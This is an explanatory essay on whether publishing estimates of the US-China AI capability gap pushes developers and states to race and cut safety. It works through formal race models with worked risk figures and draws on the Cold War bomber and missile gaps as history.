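# Does publicly measuring national AI gaps intensify the AI race?

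## National AI gaps, racing and the question of what publicity does

A national AI gap is the estimated difference in AI capability between two countries, usually between their best models. Publishers give it in months, points or per cent. The gap between the United States and China gets the most attention. On 1 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within the US Department of Commerce, estimated it at about eight months. CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, performed about as well in its own tests as an American model released eight months earlier.

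People can respond to such a number in very different ways. An official in Washington might think an eight-month lead gives American developers time for more testing, or might worry that the lead is shrinking and ask which rules are slowing developers down. An official in Beijing might conclude that one more push would close the gap, or that China is close enough not to need to gamble. A manager at an AI company in either country might consider the number when setting a release date, perhaps while a safety team is asking for three more weeks. Published gaps might lead states and developers to take more risks with safety, or might calm them by replacing guesses that were more alarming than the truth.

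Whether publicly measuring national AI gaps intensifies the race is a separate question from whether the gaps themselves do. A strong Chinese model would worry US officials even if nobody ever scored it.

### Who publishes the figures, and for whom

The most official figures come from government evaluators. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models (those among the most capable AI models at a given time), and its tasks include assessing "the state of international AI competition". In September 2025 its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In December 2025 CAISI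 published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found that it was the best Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. The eight-month figure from May 2026 is therefore part of a series of evaluations that serves a political purpose as well as a technical one.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes for a different audience, cyber defenders. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. The two recent open models trailed by four to seven months in cyber capability. Both were Chinese, but the comparison was between open and closed models rather than between countries. Defenders can use this gap to estimate how long they have to prepare before attackers can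 run similar capabilities without safeguards, and that estimate is useful regardless of who is ahead in the race. When Moonshot released a later model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested it together, again only on cyber skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the most recent frontier models.

Universities and independent trackers publish their own estimates. Stanford's yearly AI Index put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and described the gap as "effectively closed", according to MeriTalk (2026), a news outlet that covers government technology. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

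Publishers of AI gap estimates can choose whom to write for, but they have little control over who reads their work. Financial analysts write for investors, who want to know how long American companies can keep their edge. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the gap with China fell from 15 per cent early in 2026 to about 3 per cent after a DeepSeek release in September. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a story in the state-run China Daily, led with that estimate and brought it to a much wider public.

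Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) in July, the day after the release of Kimi K3. Four months later, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put China's possible lag at up to nine months.

### Racing, cutting safety and other responses

Racing means speeding up development because a rival might get there first. Cutting safety means testing less, using fewer safeguards or delaying less than one would without a rival. Everyday talk of an "AI race" does not distinguish between the two. This is a problem for evidence because racing is much easier to observe than safety cuts, as governments announce their budgets but few developers disclose which tests they skipped.

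A government that doubles its spending on data centres in response to a rival is racing, but nobody has cut safety if its developers still run every test they would have run anyway. A company can also drop two weeks of testing to ship ahead of a competitor without changing its budget. In a plain-language summary of their research on technology races, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that the top AI labs regularly publish results on capabilities, so each has some idea how close the others are, yet they continue to invest significantly in safety research. Racing still carries a risk, because faster development leaves less time for safety research to catch up, even when every developer sticks to its own procedures.

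In any race there is a leader, the side that is ahead, and a laggard, the side that is behind. Either of them has four broad ways to respond to a gap figure:

1. Speed up. The leader does this to stay ahead and the laggard to catch up. Top Chinese leaders have said that the country should accelerate AI development and become technologically self-reliant, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).
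2. Cut safety. The figure becomes an argument for shorter tests or weaker rules. Axios described the American version of the dilemma after Kimi K3: tougher safety rules could slow US labs just as China accelerates, while looser oversight could help them move faster and raise the risk of releasing dangerous capabilities.
3. Hold the rival back. The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. A government can also restrict the rival's models in its own market.
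4. Seek an agreement, under which both sides slow down, keep to common safety rules or at least tell each other more.

A government can accelerate AI development while pursuing other policies. Washington can tighten chip controls and speed up its own AI development in the same month, and the Chinese leaders who call for acceleration have also called for a global framework for AI governance.

Readers may also do nothing in response to a published gap. According to Axios, American AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Such comfort might be good for safety if the leading country uses the time for testing, or bad for it if the country relaxes and then panics when its lead disappears. Other readers may decide that the figure measures the wrong thing. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the gap between individual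 models matters less than total computing capacity, of which the United States then had roughly ten times as much as China, and warns US policymakers against overreacting to predictable Chinese advances.

### The terms of the race models

Much of the argument about publicity comes from two formal models. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends that model to allow for luck, with states as the competitors.

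Both models assume a safety-performance trade-off, in which effort or time put into safety lowers the chance of winning the race. Each side starts with some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from none to complete, and its performance falls by the amount of safety it chooses. The winner then uses the technology, and the more safety it chose, the lower the chance of a disaster, which would harm the loser as much as the winner. The trade-off need not hold for every kind of safety work, since customers will also pay for a model that does not misbehave, but without it a race would give nobody a reason to cut safety.

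An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no side can gain by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues describe how a race could reach one. A team reduces its safety a little, the others respond by reducing theirs, and this continues until the added risk of a further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning. Every side may dislike the result, but a side that becomes more careful alone just makes it easier for its rival to win. Armstrong and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of agreements that would let all the teams move away from the equilibrium together.

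How far the slide goes depends partly on enmity, which is how much a side loses when a rival wins safely, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as much as in a disaster). If a side values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, then at an enmity of 0.5 it values a rival's safe win at 0.5. It would rather win with a 40 per cent chance of disaster, which is worth 0.6 on average, than see a perfectly careful rival win. At an enmity of 0.1, the rival's safe win is worth 0.9, so the side would prefer that to the same gamble. Enmity is an input to the models, so they cannot show whether publicity changes it. It might, given that Lutnick presented NIST's DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI".

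Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When it is zero, both sides are equally likely to win regardless of effort. At the other extreme, which Armstrong and colleagues assumed, any lead guarantees a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when a technology is so new that nobody knows which approach will work, and high when developers are improving on something they already understand. It is unclear which description fits frontier AI better.

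Finally, both papers compare three cases that differ in what the sides know. With no information, no side knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues had in mind developers who know their resources fairly well but have no idea how hard the problem is. With private information, each side knows only its own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Soviet biological weapons programme, which ran in closed cities that most maps did not show. With public information, all sides know everyone's capability. States sometimes want their capability known, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as demonstrations that could deter a rival.

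Publishing a gap figure moves the world only partway from private information to public information. CAISI compares models that companies have released, so anything a company has built but not released stays private. Even for released models, the figure is an estimate.

### What publication can change

Publishing estimates of national AI gaps can change what a country believes about its rival, what it thinks the rival believes, and how much political pressure it faces at home.

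A published figure for the gap can change what a government believes about its rival, though a government with good intelligence may learn nothing from it. Governments without good intelligence have to guess, and cautious ones guess high because they prepare for the strongest rival the evidence allows, not the most likely one. In a bad case, a government starts a crash weapons programme against a rival who was not close. Albert Einstein later regretted his part in starting the American atomic bomb project for this reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as saying he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail. An accurate figure, had one existed, might have changed his mind in time. But an accurate figure can also alarm a side that wrongly thought it was well ahead.

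Publishing a gap can also change what each side believes the other knows. Suppose that Washington and Beijing both know from their own tests that the gap is small. Neither learns anything about capability when someone publishes it, but each can now be sure that the other knows, and has to expect the other to act on it, perhaps by speeding up. If the gap is wide, publication could instead reassure the leader, who can hope that a laggard who sees the distance will not gamble. In the race models, when information is public, each side learns both the size of the gap and that the other knows it, so the results don't show which kind of knowledge changes behavior.

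Publishing an AI gap can put domestic pressure on a government that already knew about it, because legislators, investors and voters then read about it too. Days after the release of Kimi K3, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that China's advances had intensified the pressure on American rivals and left US AI policy at a crossroads. A wide gap can be used to create pressure just as well, as when Lutnick concluded from the 2025 results that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Such pressure can favour export controls as easily as looser safety rules. The basic race models cannot represent it, because they treat each state as a single player who cares only about how the race turns out.

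### Three positions

Some argue, following Armstrong and colleagues, that publicizing national AI gaps raises risk because competitors who can see how close they are will cut safety to gain a small lead. On this view, capability figures are an information hazard, meaning true information that causes harm when people learn it.

Others expect accurate measurement to lower risk, since much of the danger comes from rivals overestimating each other. If both sides trusted the figures, they would plan around them instead of the worst case, and would have no reason to race against an exaggerated threat.

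According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information makes a race safer than private information when luck can easily overturn a lead, but more dangerous when even a slight lead almost settles the outcome.

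## The case that public information makes races riskier

The argument that publicity is dangerous rests mainly on the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, which appeared as an Oxford technical report in 2013 and in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. Their main result, which they call counter-intuitive, is that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. A team that sees a rival right behind it can work out how much caution it can keep without losing the race, which is often very little, while a team that knows nothing about its rivals can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only make its own victory more dangerous.

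### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build an AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins and builds the AI, and the project ends in disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

In the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), the winner expects a payoff of s and every loser expects (1 − e)s, where s is the winner's level of safety and e is enmity. Winning is therefore worth es more than a rival winning at the same level of safety. At e = 0, nobody would cut safety to win.

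One unit of capability equals the performance a team gives up by going from no safety to total safety, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 4, the best possible team's advantage in capability over the worst is four times the performance lost to total safety. If μ is 0.5, the largest possible advantage is only half that loss, so a weak team can beat a strong one by skipping precautions.

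### No information

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team shaves a small amount ε off its safety. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth es, so it gains ε × es/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and that win is now riskier by ε. The loss is ε/n. The two balance when

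s = μ/(en),

or at total safety if μ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), and zero above that point. Two teams with an enmity of 1 are perfectly safe once μ reaches 2.

Teams that don't know their relative positions have less reason to cut safety, because a small cut changes the outcome only if the race is very close. A team that cannot tell whether it is far ahead, far behind or level bears the added risk from the cut in every race it wins, but benefits only in the few that the cut decides.

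### Private information

A team that knows only its own capability x can base its safety level on x, so the equilibrium is a rule s(x). Stronger teams choose more safety but still score higher, so the most capable team always wins. With two teams, a team of capability x has a probability x/μ of being the stronger one, so its expected loss from cutting safety by ε is ε × x/μ.

The gain comes from overtaking a rival whose score lies just above. Such near misses are more common than the spread of capabilities suggests, because stronger rivals spend part of their advantage on safety and so bunch the scores together. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, scores rise at only 1 − s′, and a cut of ε gains ε × es/(μ(1 − s′)). Setting the gain equal to the cost gives, for two teams,

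s(x) = x/(1 + e),

and x/(e(n − 1) + 1) for n teams, in both cases up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a team with capability 0.4 in a two-team race chooses a safety of 0.2, and a team with capability 2 or more takes every precaution.

The overall risk is an average of 1 − s(x) over the winner's possible capabilities. With k = e(n − 1) + 1, this risk is kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) when μ ≥ k, and 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) when μ < k.

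### Public information

When all teams know each other's capabilities, only the top two teams matter, and Δ is the gap between their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues state the leader's safety level without deriving it, but it follows quickly from the payoffs above.

Suppose the leader chooses a safety of s. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the distance Δ by being that much less safe, so it must choose a safety just below s − Δ. It would then win and expect about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects (1 − e)s. The laggard is indifferent when

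s − Δ = (1 − e)s,

which gives es = Δ, and so

s = Δ/e.

This is the safest the leader can be without letting the laggard overtake it, and being any less safe would add unnecessary risk. Once Δ is as large as e, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

At an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.2 means a safety of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster, while a gap of 0.8 means a 20 per cent chance. The formula no longer includes the leader's own capability, so two highly capable teams 0.2 apart are as dangerous as two less capable teams with the same gap.

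In the limiting case of their own model, Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same safety level for the leader and a safety level of (1 − e)Δ/e for the laggard. At these levels, the laggard's score equals the leader's, and the leader wins the tie. The laggard never builds anything, but its recklessness matters because the leader could be safer and still win if the laggard were more careful.

To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average 1 − Δ/e over all the gaps that chance might produce. For n teams and a μ of at least e, the result is

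1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ),

and for a smaller μ the last term disappears. With two teams and a μ of at least e, the whole expression shrinks to e/μ − e²/(3μ²).

### What the numbers look like

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 4, the risk without information is zero because μ exceeds en = 2. With private information, the risk is 2²/(3 × 4²) = 4/48, or about 0.08. With public information, it is 1/4 − 1/48 = 11/48, or about 0.23. The same formulas give the other rows.

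| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Making capabilities public raises the risk in three of the four rows, and more than doubles it at μ = 4. When μ is 2, though, most of the increase comes before capabilities are made public. Risk rises from zero to 0.33 when each team learns its own capability, then to 0.42 when all teams learn each other's.

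Private and public information produce different levels of risk because teams cut safety under different conditions. With private information, a team takes risks only if it is weak, and since the strongest team wins, the winner is risky only when every team is weak. With public information, the top two teams only have to be close in capability. At e = 1 and μ = 4, there is a one in four chance that both teams fall below a capability of 2, where they start cutting safety under private information, and the average risk in those races is a third. There is a 44 per cent chance that the two teams are within 1 of each other, and the average risk in those races is just over a half.

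The contrast grows as capability becomes more important. The chance that n teams are all weak shrinks as 1/μⁿ, while the chance that two are close shrinks only as 1/μ. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter when information is private, but only to just over half when it is public. At μ = 8, the risk is 2 per cent with private information and 12 per cent with public information.

The effect of publication in a single race can differ greatly from the average. Suppose that enmity, e, is 1 and two teams have capabilities of 3.5 and 3.6. If each knows only its own capability, both take every precaution. Publishing the figures raises the chance of disaster from zero to 90 per cent. Now suppose that the capabilities are 0.2 and 1.4. With private information, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.7 and runs a 30 per cent risk. Publication reveals a gap too large for the weaker team to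 close, and the risk falls to zero. If the leader is weak enough to cut safety under private information, publication adds risk when the laggard has more than 1/(1 + e) of the leader's capability, which is half when e is 1 and two-thirds when e is 0.5.

### When publicity lowers risk in the same model

In the last row of the table, however, where enmity and μ are both 0.5, public information is safer than private information (0.67 against 0.78).

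Lower enmity increases safety whether or not teams can see each other's capabilities, but it helps more when they can. With public information, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety at any given gap, from Δ to 2Δ. With private information, the same reduction raises a team's safety by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5. A laggard that can see it is behind, and wouldn't much mind losing, is content to let a careful leader win. If it can't see that it is behind, it keeps cutting safety in case the race is close.

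With two teams and an enmity of 1, public and private information carry equal risk up to μ = 1, and public information is riskier above that. At any lower enmity, public information is safer over a range of small μ. For enmities up to about 0.6, that range ends at μ = ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e), or about 1.67 when e is 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with a cube in place of the first square, but the cube does not follow from the two risk formulas.

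*Racing to the precipice* overstates its result in the abstract, which says that danger increases the more teams know. Its formulas support a narrower claim. Danger is never higher when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity is high or capability matters a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the paper, where they suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping that knowledge private otherwise. They also concede that secrecy can hinder trust, which teams may need in order to reach an agreement.

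Bova and colleagues studied one such agreement, a "windfall clause" in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. This makes losing less bad, which has the same effect in the formulas as reducing enmity. If the winner gave half of its prize to causes that every team valued as much as its own success, effective enmity would halve. With an original enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.2, the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 60 per cent. They also found that the range of clauses that would benefit every firm is often wider when capabilities are public than when nobody knows who is ahead. This is some reassurance for people who worry about publicity, although such a promise is easier to imagine between companies than between Washington and Beijing.

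### Races as an information hazard

Armstrong and colleagues describe their result as a special case of an information hazard. The term comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which limits it to true information and deliberately excludes harm from false claims. If an inflated estimate of China's progress frightened Washington into dropping its safety tests, the resulting harm would be a reason to improve such estimates rather than withhold them.

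Several of Bostrom's categories fit a race. An "unveiling hazard" arises when a useful arrangement depends on shared ignorance. For example, people who don't know who will have bad luck are willing to pool their risks through insurance, but the pool can collapse once everybody knows. The no-information case is similar because teams that cannot tell the strong from the weak all settle on the same moderate caution. A "recognition hazard" arises when people privately know something but the arrangement between them depends on nobody acknowledging it. Two governments that have each privately measured a small gap are close to that position. An "attention hazard" arises when something draws attention to facts that are already available, as a league table of models does.

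Bostrom lists ways that knowledge can cause harm, but he did not try to estimate how common or serious those harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. Calling published gaps an information hazard therefore means that they could do harm, and leaves open whether they do more harm than good.

### From the model to a published gap

Developers already know roughly how good their own AI systems are, so publishing a national gap is at most a partial step from private to public information. A published gap also differs from the gap in the model.

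One difficulty is that the model measures gaps relative to how long total safety would delay the leader, while CAISI measures them in months. Converting CAISI's eight months would require knowing the length of that delay. If it were a year, the gap would be 0.67, and at an enmity of 1 the formula would give a 33 per cent chance of disaster. If it were two years, the chance would be 67 per cent. If it were six months, the leader would have no reason to cut safety. Nobody knows how long the delay would be, so the same published figure could be alarming or harmless.

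The model's relevance to national gaps also depends on who counts as a team. In the model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team. If the two strongest developers are both American, the gap to the best Chinese developer doesn't affect how careful the leader is. A national gap matters in the model only if each country acts as one team, for instance because its government decides how much testing every developer must do. Companies may feel more pressure from a domestic competitor than from a foreign one.

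More teams also make the race more dangerous when capabilities are public. At e = 1 and μ = 4, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from 0.23 to 0.45. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. But Armstrong and colleagues find that with private information and a high enough μ, extra teams reduce the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), additional players also make everyone less reckless.

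### How much depends on the assumptions

The formula Δ/e assumes that the highest score is certain to win. This certainty lets the laggard calculate exactly what it must give up to get ahead, and forces the leader to respond to the threat. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, and when they add luck to the race, public information can become the safer option.

The teams also need to know the gap exactly. Suppose that enmity is 1 and both teams trust a published gap of 0.5 when the true gap is 0.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the laggard, following its own equilibrium strategy, chooses zero. The laggard's score is then 0.3 higher than the leader's, so it wins and disaster is certain. With the correct figure, the chance of disaster would have been 80 per cent. Understating the gap also adds risk. If both teams believe the gap is 0.2 when it is 0.5, the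 leader runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster when it could have won with a 50 per cent risk. Real races are less finely balanced, and a little luck would make both results less extreme, but overstating the leader's advantage is still dangerous in this model.

The model also fixes capabilities before anyone chooses, so publicity can lead to cuts in safety but not to faster development. A laggard cannot react to a bad result by buying more chips. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models that kind of reaction. One laboratory finds evidence that its AI is dangerous and decides whether to warn the public. The warning does not directly reveal how advanced the laboratory is, but advanced projects are more likely to produce dangerous findings, so a rival may infer that the laboratory has pulled ahead. If the rival thinks this is likely enough, it brings forward its next investment,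 even though the warning has also convinced it that the hazard is real.

Ding's result supports the worry about publicity only while the lead is still contestable. News of progress then speeds up the rival, but it would discourage a rival facing an insurmountable lead. As an example of how quickly developers react, Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

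In Ding's model, laboratories report on themselves, and those with the most valuable leads withhold warnings more often because they lose most from being chased. The rival knows this, so it reads less into a warning and responds less than it otherwise would. An outside evaluator that tests every notable AI model and publishes the scores removes this restraint on the rival. Under Ding's assumptions, a rival that learned for certain that the laboratory had reached a contestable milestone would always speed up, and one that learned it had not would keep to its original plan.

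Other dynamic models are more favorable to transparency. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that in a static race like that of Armstrong and colleagues, no one can observe a rival and respond. In their model, two firms keep advancing until they decide to stop for good, and the danger of a disaster that ruins both grows as the leading firm advances. When the danger is high, each firm would like to stop, provided the other does too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain.

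Fudenberg and Koh call transparency "double-edged" even in this model. When firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Transparency helps in the model by showing whether a rival is still advancing, not how far ahead it is. A gap estimate published every few months would reveal a halt only late and indirectly.

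In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and then suppose that rivals can't see new capabilities until they are deployed. The longer capabilities stay hidden, the harder it is for the firms to keep to a careful pace, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rivals respond. Evaluations of released models don't reveal capabilities before deployment, so a government could read that its rival is eight months behind and still fear what the rival has not yet deployed.

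In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the assumption that matters most for the dispute over publicity is that teams judge the odds correctly before anything is published. A team with private information does not know its rival's capability, but it knows the true range of possibilities and how likely each one is, so its guesses are right on average. It never mistakes a weak rival for a strong one because of a boastful speech or a bad intelligence report, and it never prepares for the worst case out of caution. The model therefore compares publication with the most sensible form of ignorance, in which there are no exaggerated fears to correct.

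## The case that accurate measurement calms rivals

Supporters of better measurement expect a government without good figures to overestimate its rivals. They argue that governments plan for the worst case because losing a war is worse than wasting money on defense, and that the people who supply the estimates often benefit from high ones. If this is right, an accurate figure will usually be less frightening than the guess it replaces.

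In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's level of safety equals the gap when enmity is 1. A frightened leader that believes the gap is 0.1 when it is really 0.6 therefore runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster. If it knew the true gap, the risk would fall to 40 per cent.

Correcting the opposite error can raise the risk. A leader that believes the gap is 0.6 when it is really 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.6. As long as the laggard keeps its own safety above 0.5, the leader still wins and the risk is 40 per cent. Learning the truth would scare the leader into cutting its safety to 0.1, and the risk would rise to 90 per cent. A correction calms only a side that overrated its rival, so the argument holds only if sides usually overestimate their rivals.

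### Mistaken sprints

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Belfield and Ruhl warn of "mistaken sprints", crash weapons programmes that a country begins because it wrongly thinks a rival is close. Their earliest example is the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein, Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and other scientists urged the United States to act because they feared that Germany would get the atomic bomb first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments chief and his physicists thought that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and German industry needed the materials and workers for other weapons. In 1944 the United States spent 0.4 per cent of its gross domestic product on the project, although no other country was seriously racing to build a bomb. The Soviet Union also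 stole American secrets, which helped it build its own bomb sooner.

Belfield and Ruhl report, without quoting either man, that Einstein and Szilard later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives. Einstein's regret fits the argument well because it depended on the German project's failure, which was a fact about the rival.

A good figure might not have stopped the project. President Roosevelt approved the work in October 1941, eight months before Hitler's decision, and Belfield and Ruhl themselves think the scientists were right to push for a bomb given how little they knew in 1942. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original reason for the project, but work continued until the bombing of Hiroshima three months later. By then the weapon was nearly finished and the United States was still at war with Japan. Good intelligence might have kept the project smaller,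 but only if it had arrived early.

Belfield and Ruhl think that AI may be especially prone to mistaken sprints, because software is harder to verify than traditional weapons. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could easily fake an AI advance and lead others to spend heavily on trying to copy something unachievable. In 2022 they thought some of Washington's warnings about an "AI gap" with China were overheated. The label "mistaken sprint" fits less well now, because it applies only if the rival is far away or not racing, and by CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap, the rival is fairly close.

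### From the bomber gap to the missile gap

The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is a better test, because historians can now compare what American officials believed with what the Soviet Union had. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* includes the CIA's internal history of the episode and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who traces the missile gap back to an air show.

In July 1955 American attachés in Moscow counted 28 Bison bombers overhead. Air Force analysts assumed about twice as many existed, and in 1956 the American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. One theory is that the Soviets inflated the count by flying the same planes past more than once. The historian Tim Naftali told this as fact in 2011 at the JFK Library forum *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, but Kaplan notes in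 his chapter that nobody has confirmed it. CIA economists later studied the tail numbers visible in photographs and worked out that the factory was building Bisons in batches of five, not the ten assumed in the forecast.

The bomber forecast collapsed in 1957, just as the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States expected to have 65 by 1961. In his chapter for Bird and Bird, Kaplan finds no solid evidence behind the missile forecast. Air Force analysts had taken the figure of 500 from the bomber forecast and applied it to missiles.

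Analysts had assumed that Moscow wanted to be able to attack a long list of American targets, calculated that this would take about 500 bombers, and then favoured whatever evidence fitted that number. If the Soviet force was too small for a first strike, they had misjudged Soviet intentions as well as production. Kaplan told the JFK Library forum that this made even the CIA's sceptics reluctant to believe their own findings.

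The forecasts were also easy to misread. Greg Thielmann, a former US diplomat, explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the agencies projected how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, while the American figures showed how many the United States planned to build. The comparison therefore set a Soviet worst case against an ordinary American plan. Congress did not receive a forecast of what the Soviet Union would probably do until January 1960, when Defense Secretary Thomas Gates presented one.

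Many senators distrusted the new method because it produced smaller numbers. Bird and Bird describe the hearing on 29 January 1960, where Senator Lyndon Johnson announced that his colleagues would question the CIA director, Allen Dulles, about why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles replied that the CIA simply had more evidence than before. The historian John Prados told the JFK Library forum that Dulles would not discuss the secret estimate, so Senator Stuart Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12, roughly the forecast number of Soviet missiles and the number of American ones. Dulles did, and Prados said the next day's *New York Times* reported that the head of the CIA had conceded a three-to-one Soviet advantage.

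### Sputnik as a public demonstration

Sputnik was the closest thing the period had to a public measurement of the gap between rivals. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear it, and the Soviet lead in launching satellites was real. Bird and Bird describe how the United States responded to Sputnik and the ICBM test with new science and engineering studies, financial aid for students, and new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Accurate public information sped up this race, which is evidence against the view that accurate measurement calms rivals.

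Proponents of measurement can reply that the worst of the alarm came from what people inferred from Sputnik. The Soviet Union had shown that it could build one very powerful rocket, and Americans took this as evidence that it would soon have hundreds. But the SS-6, the missile whose modified version launched Sputnik, was a poor weapon. Crews could not leave it fueled for long, it needed enormous support facilities, and the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational location. Sputnik showed what the best Soviet rocket could do, but the military balance depended on how many missiles were ready to fire. Comparing two countries' best AI models could lead to the same mistake, since the comparison does not show how many copies each country can run or what it uses them for.

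A visible lead can also make the side that holds it less interested in cooperating. After Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961, President Kennedy privately offered the Soviets a joint space programme. Naftali said at the JFK Library forum that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused because the Soviets now thought they might be able to compete and did not want to give up such a source of prestige.

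### Who gained from the large numbers

The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force was the best argument for them. The CIA history in Bird and Bird shows how closely each service's forecast followed its interests. In August 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 700 ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected 200. The CIA's director preferred an estimate of 400, and the actual number was 91.

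Interested parties made even nearly correct figures less credible. Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the Army and Navy figures seriously, partly because their motives were so obvious. The head of naval intelligence had also erred in the other direction, not believing for years that the first Soviet atomic test had happened. Governments sometimes underrate their rivals too, and the truth would then be alarming.

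Companies and politicians used the missile gap for their own purposes. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Symington that CIA staff were hiding Soviet missile tests from their director. The CIA had counted only six ICBM tests, but the Soviets were forecast to deploy a hundred missiles soon, and in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready. Lanphier concluded that the count was wrong, but the error was in the forecast. Symington, who was preparing to run for president, took up the accusation. Kennedy, who won the nomination, also campaigned on the missile gap, and as president he joked in a secretly recorded conversation that he had helped to spread the myth.

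Khrushchev also benefited, at least for a while. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and, according to the Arms Control Association, he told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. Naftali thinks that Khrushchev saw no alternative because he knew how weak his country was, and that he did not realize he was encouraging the Americans to build more.

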